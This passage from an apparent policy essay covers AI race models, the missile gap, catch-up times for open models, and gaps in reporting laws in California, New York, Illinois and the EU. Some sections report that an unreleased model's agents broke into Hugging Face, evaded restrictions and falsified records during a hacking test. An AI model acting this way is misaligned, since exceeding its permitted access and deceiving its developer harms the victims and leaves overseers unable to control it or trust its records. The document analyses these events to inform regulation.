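- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, or skill at building AI, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ.
- μ is therefore the range of skill. If it is large, skill mostly decides the race. If it is small, a team can easily make up for weakness by cutting corners.
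- *s* is the level of precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- *e* is enmity. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's works, and 0 after a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own precautions.

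Take two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 2, and suppose that their capabilities are 1.4 and 1.0.

1. **Nobody knows any team's capability, including their own.** Both teams choose *s* = μ/(*en*), which is 1. If a team cut its precautions slightly, its chance of winning would rise by half the amount of the cut. But it would also have a 50% chance of winning anyway, and then the cut would only make its AI more dangerous. The two effects cancel out, so both teams take full precautions and there is no disaster.
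2. **Each team knows only its own capability.** Each chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), or half its capability. The stronger team takes precautions of 0.7 and the weaker team 0.5. The stronger team wins, with a 30% chance of disaster. Strong teams are more careful because they expect to win anyway.
3. **Everyone knows everything.** The stronger team now has to make overtaking pointless. To overtake, the weaker team would need precautions more than 0.4 below the leader's, because 0.4 is the gap in capability. That stops being worthwhile once the leader lowers its own precautions to the gap divided by *e*, which is 0.4. The chance of disaster is 60%.

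More information lowers the risk for some pairs of teams. If the capabilities were 1.9 and 0.5, a leader who knew this could take full precautions and still win. A leader who knew only its own capability would choose a precaution level of 0.95, leaving a 5% risk. The table gives the average risk over all possible pairs, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

| Enmity *e* | Range of skill μ | No information | Own capability only | Both capabilities |
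|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that danger increases the more teams know about each other. The last row is an exception. They acknowledge later in the paper that when enmity is low and skill matters little, it is safer for teams to know each other's capabilities. The zeros are also of little use to a company deciding whether to announce something, because it already has a fair idea of how good its own model is. Its choice is between the last two columns.

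The results depend heavily on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, so a tiny cut in precautions can decide a close race. The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that an announcement reveals how strong a team is without teaching its rivals anything.

All the teams are also in the race from the start, so news of progress can't draw in new ones. If a third team joined the example in the first row, the risk with full information would rise from 42% to 53%. Attracting a new competitor would therefore do slightly more harm than revealing capabilities to an existing one.

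The model's most important omission for this debate is the reaction of people outside the race. Supporters of disclosure want legislators, independent researchers and the public to put pressure on the teams. Because the model leaves out this pressure, it can estimate one harm of disclosure but can't weigh that harm against the benefits.

### When the leader might still lose

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced the rule that the highest score always wins. In their version, a team with score *k*₁ beats one with score *k*₂ with probability

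exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

The parameter *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0, each team has an equal chance of winning. A team with a lead of 0.4 wins 69% of the time at *m* = 2 and 98% of the time at *m* = 10. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

In the simulation with enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m*, the decisiveness of the race, is above about 6, where a lead of 0.4 wins 92% of the time. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer because teams compete less when they learn they are far apart. Teams that learn they are close are tempted to cut corners, but the temptation is strong only if a small advantage nearly guarantees victory.

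They also tried a version in which the loser could cause disasters, and the risk rose whatever the teams knew. This version seems closer to real AI development, since the OpenAI prototype that attacked Hugging Face didn't have to win any race to do harm.

It is unclear how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology improves on an existing one, because developers know what extra effort will achieve. Decisiveness was low in early atomic research, when estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. AI companies can predict much of what a larger training run will do, which suggests high decisiveness. But the best public model changes every few weeks, so a small lead today guarantees little. That could change if one company automated its research and pulled away from the others. If so, openness about capabilities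 would be fairly safe now but riskier near the end of the race, when Kokotajlo most wants it.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, which Emery-Xu and colleagues cite, describes another model, in which a larger gap between rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. Announcing a big lead might therefore calm a commercial competitor but frighten a hostile government. In the Armstrong model, by contrast, a larger known gap never makes the leader less careful.

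### Openness about what, exactly

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) separately considers the effects of developers sharing their science and code, their safety techniques, their goals, or information about what their systems can do.

Bostrom was most worried about developers sharing their science and code. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. In a race that close, a leader can't pause for six months to finish a safety mechanism, or use a safe version of its AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, without losing the lead. Sharing matters less early on, because ideas from long before the critical period will probably have spread by then even if nobody publishes them.

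He thought openness about capabilities had mixed effects. It helps society prepare and lets people invest in safety where it is most needed, but it might intensify the race, as in the Armstrong model he cited. It would also make it easier for a government to see when to take over a project. He thought openness about safety techniques was good as long as it didn't reveal much else.

The three papers disagree less than they appear to. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that whether rivals should know each other's capabilities depends on enmity and on how much skill matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues add decisiveness as a third factor. Bostrom gives no such threshold and mainly objects to sharing the means of building the system. None of the papers shows that a company should always hide what its models can do.

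### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry nuclear weapons to the United States. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Outsiders couldn't check his claim, and American agencies produced very different estimates. The forecasts from 1960 in the table come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

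| Estimate of Soviet ICBMs ready on launchers | 1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Joint intelligence estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |

Photographs from Corona spy satellites helped to correct the error. According to the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*, the new secretary of defence, Robert McNamara, and his deputy examined them in January 1961. The launchers were large enough to spot easily, but the pictures showed none. In September, the *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961) announced a "sharp downward revision" and noted that Soviet propaganda had carefully cultivated an image of great missile strength. The revised estimate may still have been too high, since Emery-Xu and colleagues put the true number of Soviet missiles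 at four, compared with 40 American missiles.

They treat the missile gap as a case in which ignorance made a race worse. The United States built missiles quickly because it thought it was behind, and they suggest that credible information from the Soviets might have prevented this. They also quote Albert Einstein, who urged Roosevelt to pursue atomic research but later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

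The timing doesn't fit this account very well. The United States had 40 missiles when satellites corrected its estimate of the Soviet force and more than 1,000 by 1965, so it built over 95% of them after the correction. The government may have planned some of these earlier, and the September estimate still projected a steep rise in Soviet numbers. But McNamara (1967), in *Mutual Deterrence*, gave a reason that would have applied anyway, which was that security required planning for a "worst plausible case".

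The missile gap is also a poor test of how rivals respond to silence, because the Soviets boasted about their missiles while keeping the details secret. The Americans had reason to be afraid and no way to check whether the boasts were true. An AI company does something similar when its staff hint at an extraordinary internal model that nobody outside can test. The company would probably do better to say nothing or to let an independent evaluator test the model and publish the results.

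### How fast rivals catch up

If rivals match a new AI model within months, the leader has less to lose by announcing it. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best closed model wasn't clearly better. This method favors open models, because one counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of statistical resamples. If the open model must score higher outright, the lag grows to six months. An earlier Epoch AI study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

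The real gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train them harder for the public ones, and Epoch AI couldn't include closed models that companies had never released.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) measures how long open models took to match the first important closed model of each new kind. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1, from September 2024. They took 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2, two models from late 2025 that could do long tasks as agents. The researchers conclude that the time halves with each generation, but they have only three generations, and the latest figure depends on which company's model they use. The open model Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their tests by August 2026, about ten weeks after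 Fable's release, though they still preferred Fable for their own work.

Both studies start counting when a company releases a model, often months after training it, so rivals were further behind than these figures suggest. The studies also can't show what would have happened if the leaders had announced nothing. A rival that matches a model four months later may have learned from the announcement, copied the model's answers, or already been working on the same thing.

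### What the news gives away

An announcement always reveals that a result is possible, which can matter even to rivals already pursuing it. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. President Eisenhower, who had not been in a hurry, then made the American satellite programme a priority again, and the first American satellite reached orbit four months later. The news seems to have made the US government try harder at a project it had already started.

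When one AI company announces progress, its rivals have often already been working on the same idea. DeepSeek opened its preview of R1 ten weeks after OpenAI released an early version of o1. OpenAI's success may have encouraged DeepSeek, but Cloutier and colleagues note that by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on letting models compute for longer before answering. Claude Mythos Preview is a clearer case. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which came close to it in cybersecurity, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement and four weeks after the leak. OpenAI could hardly have planned, trained and tested a new model in that time.

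This is decent evidence that leading companies don't need an announcement to keep up. It is weaker evidence about companies or governments that haven't yet decided to join the race. For them, proof that something works may justify spending billions.

Explaining how a result was achieved gives away much more than announcing it. Outside researchers simplified the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days, and others soon reused the training method that OpenAI's long-running model had posted. A proof or a short training method is easier to copy than a frontier model, which also needs a lot of computing power, but knowing the method still saves a rival from having to find it. Even if a company publishes only its test results, competitors may guess part of the method from which scores improved.

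A public release also gives rivals outputs that they can train their own models to imitate. Cloutier and colleagues mention this technique, distillation, as one reason why nothing stays secret forever, but they don't measure how much of the catching up it explains. Measuring that would require comparing models that companies released with equally good ones that they only announced. Mythos Preview is one model that was only announced, and OpenAI nearly matched it without public access to its outputs. A smaller developer that relies more on imitation might not have managed this.

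A developer that discloses a model's capabilities without releasing it withholds the model's outputs and most of the method. The remaining risk is that the news makes a rival try harder.

### Rivals who are racing or spying already

A competitor that has already cut its precautions to the minimum and is using every chip it can get has little room to speed up. This is roughly why Kokotajlo came to believe that rivals would race about as hard without openness. He may be right about the largest AI companies, but even they sometimes have precautions left to give up. OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, and an alarming announcement from a competitor that month would have made the pause harder to defend.

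If a rival has good spies, a company that keeps its progress secret may be hiding it only from the public. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat a world where espionage makes secrets impossible as equivalent to one where everyone announces their capabilities. Rivals then race as they would under full disclosure. The Soviet Union did this after its spies reported on the Manhattan Project.

Secrecy is more useful against a rival that hasn't started racing. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race. They point to the hostility between South Africa and the two superpowers, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the superpowers already had far larger arsenals and no reason to race a country with six bombs. The secrecy was also incomplete, since by their account the United States was suspicious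 enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to South Africa.

A leader who fears a race can also try to make losing less frightening. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. That country would need some evidence that the leader had something to share, which is hard to provide in secret. Bostrom similarly thought that developers would have less reason to put speed before safety if they expected to benefit from a rival's success. In the first row of the Armstrong table, hiding capabilities lowers the risk of disaster from 42% to 33%. Halving enmity instead, with capabilities still public, lowers it to 23%.

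## What the law now requires before release

California and the European Union already require some reports from AI companies, and reporting laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Each law has a reporting trigger, the event or threshold that starts a duty to report. Most triggers depend on how much computing power the company used for training, how much money it earns, or whether outsiders can use the model. A company with a powerful secret model may not meet any of them.

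### The American order of 2023

For almost fifteen months, the United States had a rule that covered training runs before they finished. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about supplies for national defence, to demand information from AI companies. This applied to any company that developed, or intended to develop, a model with more than 10^26 operations of training compute, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

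Companies had to tell the Department of Commerce about current and planned training, how they protected the model's weights, and how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave. Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power. These rules applied whether or not the company had customers or planned a release.

In September 2024 the department proposed quarterly reports on activities planned for the next six months, but it never finished the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The reports were confidential, so a secret model would still have surprised the public, but one authority would have known about it in advance. The maximum penalty for not complying was a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine would not have deterred a company that could afford such a training run, though the prison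 sentence might have deterred its executives.

No binding federal rule has replaced the order, and the main federal proposals are still bills. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball describes companies starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that Trump laid out in 2026. The government used export control law to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, which was already public by then.

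### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. The text, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of how capable it is. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the computing the model does when people use it.

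A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26. It is a "large" one if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's demands apply only to large developers:

- They must publish a safety framework. It has to explain how they assess catastrophic risk, including from internal use, and how they review their safeguards before releasing a model or using it "extensively internally".
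- They must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. This is due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the company chooses.
- By the time they release a new covered model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card is enough. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts, such as the model's languages and intended uses.

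Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The release duty covers limited releases, because "deploy" means making a model available to any third party. But it doesn't cover giving someone access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A programme like Project Glasswing could be covered or exempt, since its partners were both using Mythos to repair their software and finding out what it could do.

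In its findings, the Legislature hoped that incident reports would help the state respond if dangerous "advanced capabilities emerge", but the law does not require a company to do anything when they first emerge. If a model unexpectedly learns to hack into banks during training, the company does not have to report this before its next internal-use summary, and then only if it is a large developer and has assessed the risk. The summary is exempt from California's public records law, so the public would not see it.

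Earlier versions of the bill went further, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Amendments removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosure requirements, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. A $1 million penalty would equal less than two hours of OpenAI's 2025 spending on experiments, publicly estimated at $5–6 billion for the year.

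The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has already accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The group's complaint said OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its latest models. A large developer that breaks its own framework violates SB 53. But Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, point out that the law sets no minimum standard for the framework. A company can therefore lower its risk of a violation by promising less.

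The state has to publish an anonymised summary of incident reports every year, starting on 1 January 2027. Until then the public can read companies' frameworks and system cards, but can't tell how many incidents those companies have reported. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, which could matter for a secret government project.

### New York and Illinois

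New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is nearly identical to SB 53 in most respects. Its definition of deployment, published frameworks and quarterly internal-use summaries all match California's. The main differences that *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* identifies are these:

- Companies have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.
- Large developers must register with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a covered model in New York, and renew every two years.
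- The law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.
- It gives employees no whistleblower protection of its own.

New York learns from registration which companies to watch, but not which models they have. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the maximum fine as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois is also the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could discover omissions in a company's summaries, which California has no regular way of doing. But a company could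 build and use several generations of models between annual audits.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that the model will pass it. According to the Act's preamble, companies can know this before training ends because they plan their computing in advance. Of the rules in force, this one is closest to the revoked American order because it can give an authority notice of an unfinished model.

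The company may argue that its model is not dangerous. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its capabilities and number of users. Companies with designated models must assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

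The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. Delaney and colleagues show that the Code counts a company's own use of a model as "use", and lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of risk that companies must assess. Signatories must also describe how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They have between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on how bad it is.

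A company must give the EU its detailed report on a model only when it places the model on the market. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* explains that, for a purely internal model, regulators mainly get a high-level description of the company's safety procedures.

It is uncertain whether the Act covers purely internal models. It applies to AI systems that a company puts into service in the EU "for own use", and the preamble says that a model built into such a system counts as being on the market. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* concludes that this would cover most models in operational internal use, because staff need to connect a model to tools and data before it is much use. But the same passage exempts models used for purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.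 OpenAI might struggle to use this exemption for a model that writes much of the code in its products. A straight-shot company could use it more easily, because it has no products.

The table sets the rules side by side.

| Rule | Trigger | Recipient and deadline | Content | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, 2023–2025 | Developing or planning a model above 10^26, or having a very large cluster | Commerce Department, on a continuing basis | Planned training, security, test results | $10,000 and a year in prison |
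| SB 53, release | Giving third parties a model above 10^26 | The public, by the day of release | Basic facts; large developers add risk summaries | $1 million, for large developers |
| SB 53, internal use | Internal use of such a model by a large developer | Emergency Services, normally every three months | Confidential summary of risk assessments | $1 million |
| SB 53, incident | A critical safety incident | Emergency Services in 15 days; an appropriate authority in 24 hours if lives are at risk | What happened, and whether it involved internal use | $1 million, for large developers |
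| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much as in California, with a link to New York | Financial Services office; 72 hours for incidents | As in California, plus registration | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Being a large frontier developer, for the audit | An independent auditor, yearly from 2028 | Audit of the developer | Not compared here |
| EU AI Act | A model above 10^25, or one the Commission designates | European Commission, within two weeks | Notification; a detailed report comes with release | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

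### The break-in that nobody had to report

California concluded that the Hugging Face break-in, carried out mostly by an unreleased model, did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The break-in was the kind of event these laws might seem to be meant for.

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has blamed the compute threshold. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports his view that relying on 10^26 alone left the incident outside the rules. But a lower threshold might not have been enough, because the law's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It includes only:

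1. theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes death or injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident;
3. loss of control that causes death or injury;
4. a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to produce such behaviour.

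Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and nothing suggests damage close to $1 billion. Only the fourth kind could plausibly apply. The agents evaded restrictions and falsified some records, but during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the test was designed to produce such behaviour, and the state could reply that it was designed to produce hacking, not deception.

OpenAI staff had seen the first signs in late May. If the law had required a report within 15 days, California would have known by the middle of June, about four weeks before the break-in. Officials might not have understood the report, however, since OpenAI's own leaders did not.

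The EU's Code might have worked a little better. It covers serious incidents throughout a model's life, even if the company never releases the model, and gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But OpenAI told the public one day after connecting its agents to the break-in, so the deadline would not have sped up disclosure, and the useful information was what staff had seen in May.

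OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, a broader Wiener bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

California could still act without an SB 53 report. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena for details of OpenAI's model security. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that he sued in November, arguing that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack. A subpoena can get far more information from a company than a quarterly summary provides, but Bonta knew to send one only because the victim of the break-in had gone public.

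### Three gaps

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, written in January 2026, compares the EU, California and New York rules with a bill then before Congress. It finds that all of them were designed for products, which a company develops, tests and then sells. Internal models don't follow this order, which leaves three gaps.

California and New York expect companies to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively internally", but neither state defines "extensively". It could refer to the number of staff using the model, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. A model that helps ten researchers design its successor might matter more than one that drafts emails for five thousand employees. A company can also describe the same work as research or as operations, and using an AI to improve the next one is both.

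Assessments happen at fixed times, but an internal model can change every day. The paper gives the example of a company that assesses a model in January, then fine-tunes it daily throughout February and connects it to new tools. By March the model may be very different, even though the company considered no single change material. The EU asks for a new assessment when a model's capabilities or tools change materially, which is better than a fixed date, but the company still decides which changes are material.

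Even when a model doesn't change, a company could start and finish a period of internal use between two quarterly reports. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it. Three months could also be a long time in AI research. In the earlier illustration, where capability doubles every four months, it would grow by a factor of 1.7 between quarterly reports at the ordinary pace and by 4.8 at triple that pace.

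Finally, regulators lack information. They can't ask good questions about a model they don't know exists, and California doesn't even keep a register of the developers its law covers. The summaries it receives contain the company's conclusions but not the test data behind them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as a way of trusting companies to manage risks while government bodies verify their claims. The law does rely on that trust, but it is hard to find much verification in its text, since it gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a model or demand the underlying results. The paper does acknowledge that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

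Whistleblowers can fill part of this gap. SB 53 protects employees who work on safety incidents at frontier developers. Their employer can't punish them for telling the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. This protection is broader than the reporting rules because it includes dangers from models trained with less than 10^26 operations. But it depends on someone noticing the danger and being willing to risk their career to report it, and amendments to the bill removed protection for contractors.

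### A laboratory with no products

Suppose a laboratory has no product or revenue, and all its staff and computers are in California. It trains a model with 8×10^25 operations and uses it only internally, for AI research. The model turns out to be better than anything the public has seen.

The model is below California's threshold, so the laboratory is not a frontier developer and has no duties under SB 53. It wouldn't have to report even a critical safety incident. SB 53's whistleblower rules don't apply either, although employees who report a violation of the law keep their ordinary protection. New York's law also doesn't apply, for the same reason, and Illinois requires audits only of large developers.

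The model is eight times over the EU's threshold, but the laboratory has not placed it on the European market or put it to use there. If the laboratory opened an office in Paris and let staff there use the model, European regulators could argue that it had put the system into service. The laboratory would reply that this use was a purely internal process and was not essential to any product, because it had no products.

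The revoked American order would not have covered the model either, but it might have covered the computers. It applied to clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that size, running at 40% of its maximum, would finish the training in about 23 days. One a quarter as large would take about three months, and the order would have covered neither it nor the model.

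Now suppose the laboratory uses 3×10^26 operations instead, and everything else stays the same. If it already intends to use that many operations when it starts training, it becomes a frontier developer that day, but it takes on few new duties.

| Law | Model of 8×10^25 | Model of 3×10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, routine reports | None | None, because there is no release and no revenue |
| SB 53, other duties | None | Report critical incidents, make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and don't punish whistleblowers |
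| RAISE Act | None | None without a link to New York; incident reports with one |
| Illinois audit | None | None, because the laboratory is not large |
| EU AI Act | Probably none without a link to the EU | The same |
| Revoked US order | At most the cluster | Planned training, security and test results |

Even the duty to report incidents is weaker than it looks, because SB 53's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. The attorney general could not use it to fine this laboratory for failing to report an incident. An employee who suffered retaliation for speaking up could sue, but that remedy depends on an employee speaking up in the first place.

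If the laboratory then sold its model and earned $2 billion in 2027, it would have to publish the basic facts at launch. It would not become a large developer until 1 January 2028, because that status depends on revenue in the previous calendar year. Until then, it could build a much stronger model and use it internally without sending the state any summary.

### Why the thresholds miss capable models

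The example is plausible, even though most people would expect the world's best model to need an enormous training run. McCandlish and Kaplan both disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 operations. So a company at the frontier was regularly building models that California does not count as frontier models. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining.

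The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply to backslashN that Mythos and Fable could have used more. If they did, SB 53 covers Anthropic's strongest models and misses only the second tier, which is less alarming. Anthropic publishes system cards for models on both sides of the threshold, but those for the smaller models are voluntary, and another company could choose not to publish them.

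Unreleased models matter most for sudden disclosure. SB 53's quarterly summaries concern internal use of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a large developer finds a more efficient method and trains its best internal model with 9×10^25 operations, it can leave that model out, even if it files every summary on time. The more original the method, the more likely this is, and the more the method would surprise outsiders.

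McCandlish said that Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals. The recommendation is more credible because it would bring more of Anthropic's own models under the law.

Lowering the threshold would help for a while. If efficiency improves by a factor of 3 a year, as Stix and colleagues assumed for the ordinary pace, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^25 in about two years and one month. At a factor of 9 a year, the same drop will take just over one year. Legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would also cover more old, harmless models.

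Compute has a great advantage as a trigger because a company can calculate it before training begins, whereas it can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. A rule based purely on capability would usually apply too late to give notice of a training run. The EU's combination of a compute presumption and a power to designate other models is therefore more sensible, although the Commission can't designate an internal model it doesn't know about.

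The revenue threshold is harder to defend. The Legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and revenue is easy to check. But a laboratory can buy chips with investors' money, which doesn't count as revenue. SSI has reportedly raised $8 billion from investors, sixteen times California's threshold. Nvidia's revenue would count only if Nvidia controlled SSI, because the law includes the revenue of affiliates but not of ordinary shareholders.

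California has planned for its definitions to become outdated. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to change what counts as a frontier model or a large developer. It must consider whether outsiders could verify which models and developers meet the definitions. The Legislature would have to pass any changes.

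## Rules that could give earlier notice

A laboratory that no reporting law covers could still tell the public about its model. If responsible laboratories always did so, people could distrust the ones that kept quiet, and there would be less need for new rules. Economists have studied when voluntary disclosure works this way.

### Why silence can last

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why a seller might reveal even fairly bad news when no law requires it. If buyers know that the seller has the information and could prove it, they will assume that a silent seller is hiding something worse.

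Suppose several AI companies each have a powerful unreleased model. Outside experts would rate each model's danger at 20, 40, 60 or 80 out of 100, and each rating is equally likely. Every company wants to look as safe as possible, and none can lie.

1. If they all keep quiet, outsiders assume the average, 50. Companies rated 20 or 40 look better if they publish, so they do.
2. Outsiders now know that a silent company has a rating of 60 or 80, and assume 70. Companies rated 60 therefore publish too.
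3. Only the companies rated 80 are still silent, and everyone can work out why.

In 1985 Ronald Dye showed that silence can last when outsiders don't know whether there is anything to disclose. In his model, investors can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news.

To apply this to AI, suppose that half the companies have no powerful model, so their danger is 0. If every company keeps quiet, outsiders assume each has a danger of 25. A company rated 20 therefore publishes, which raises the assumed danger of the silent ones to about 26. Companies rated 40, 60 or 80 would look more dangerous if they published, so they keep quiet. If only one company in ten has a powerful model, outsiders assume a danger of 5, and even a company rated 20 keeps quiet.

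A company with a secret model can stay silent without standing out, because most silent companies have nothing to report. A rule might therefore help a lot even if it only made companies disclose whether they have a model well ahead of anything public. Outsiders could then be suspicious of a company that admitted to such a model and said no more. They would still need a way to check what companies told them, and companies would still have a reason to withhold details that helped their rivals.

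### What companies publish voluntarily

OpenAI has disclosed more than the law requires about how it uses AI in its own research. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. For every day of human work, the research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from AI agents.

OpenAI published new figures on 18 November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median had reached $2,400 a day in October, and agents were working 5.7 days for every day a researcher worked. They completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%.

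*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model. OpenAI also acknowledged that researchers had changed which tasks they delegated, so better task choices might explain part of the improvement.

The two reports show how much an outsider could miss by waiting a year for the next one. The median researcher's spending roughly quadrupled in about two months, unless OpenAI changed how it counted. But the figures are hard to compare with anyone else's. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, based partly on Claude's own ratings. "Leading" a task under supervision differs from finishing one unaided, so the figures don't show which company is further ahead.

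Neither company's figures show how good its best unreleased model is, and either company could stop publishing them at any time. OpenAI itself wants a legal requirement, and wrote in September that it and other companies should have to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

### What a report should contain

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* sorts the useful information into four categories. The table gives one question from each.

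| Category | Example question | What the answer could reveal | Why a company might object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones in areas such as hacking? | The internal–public gap | Rivals may speed up |
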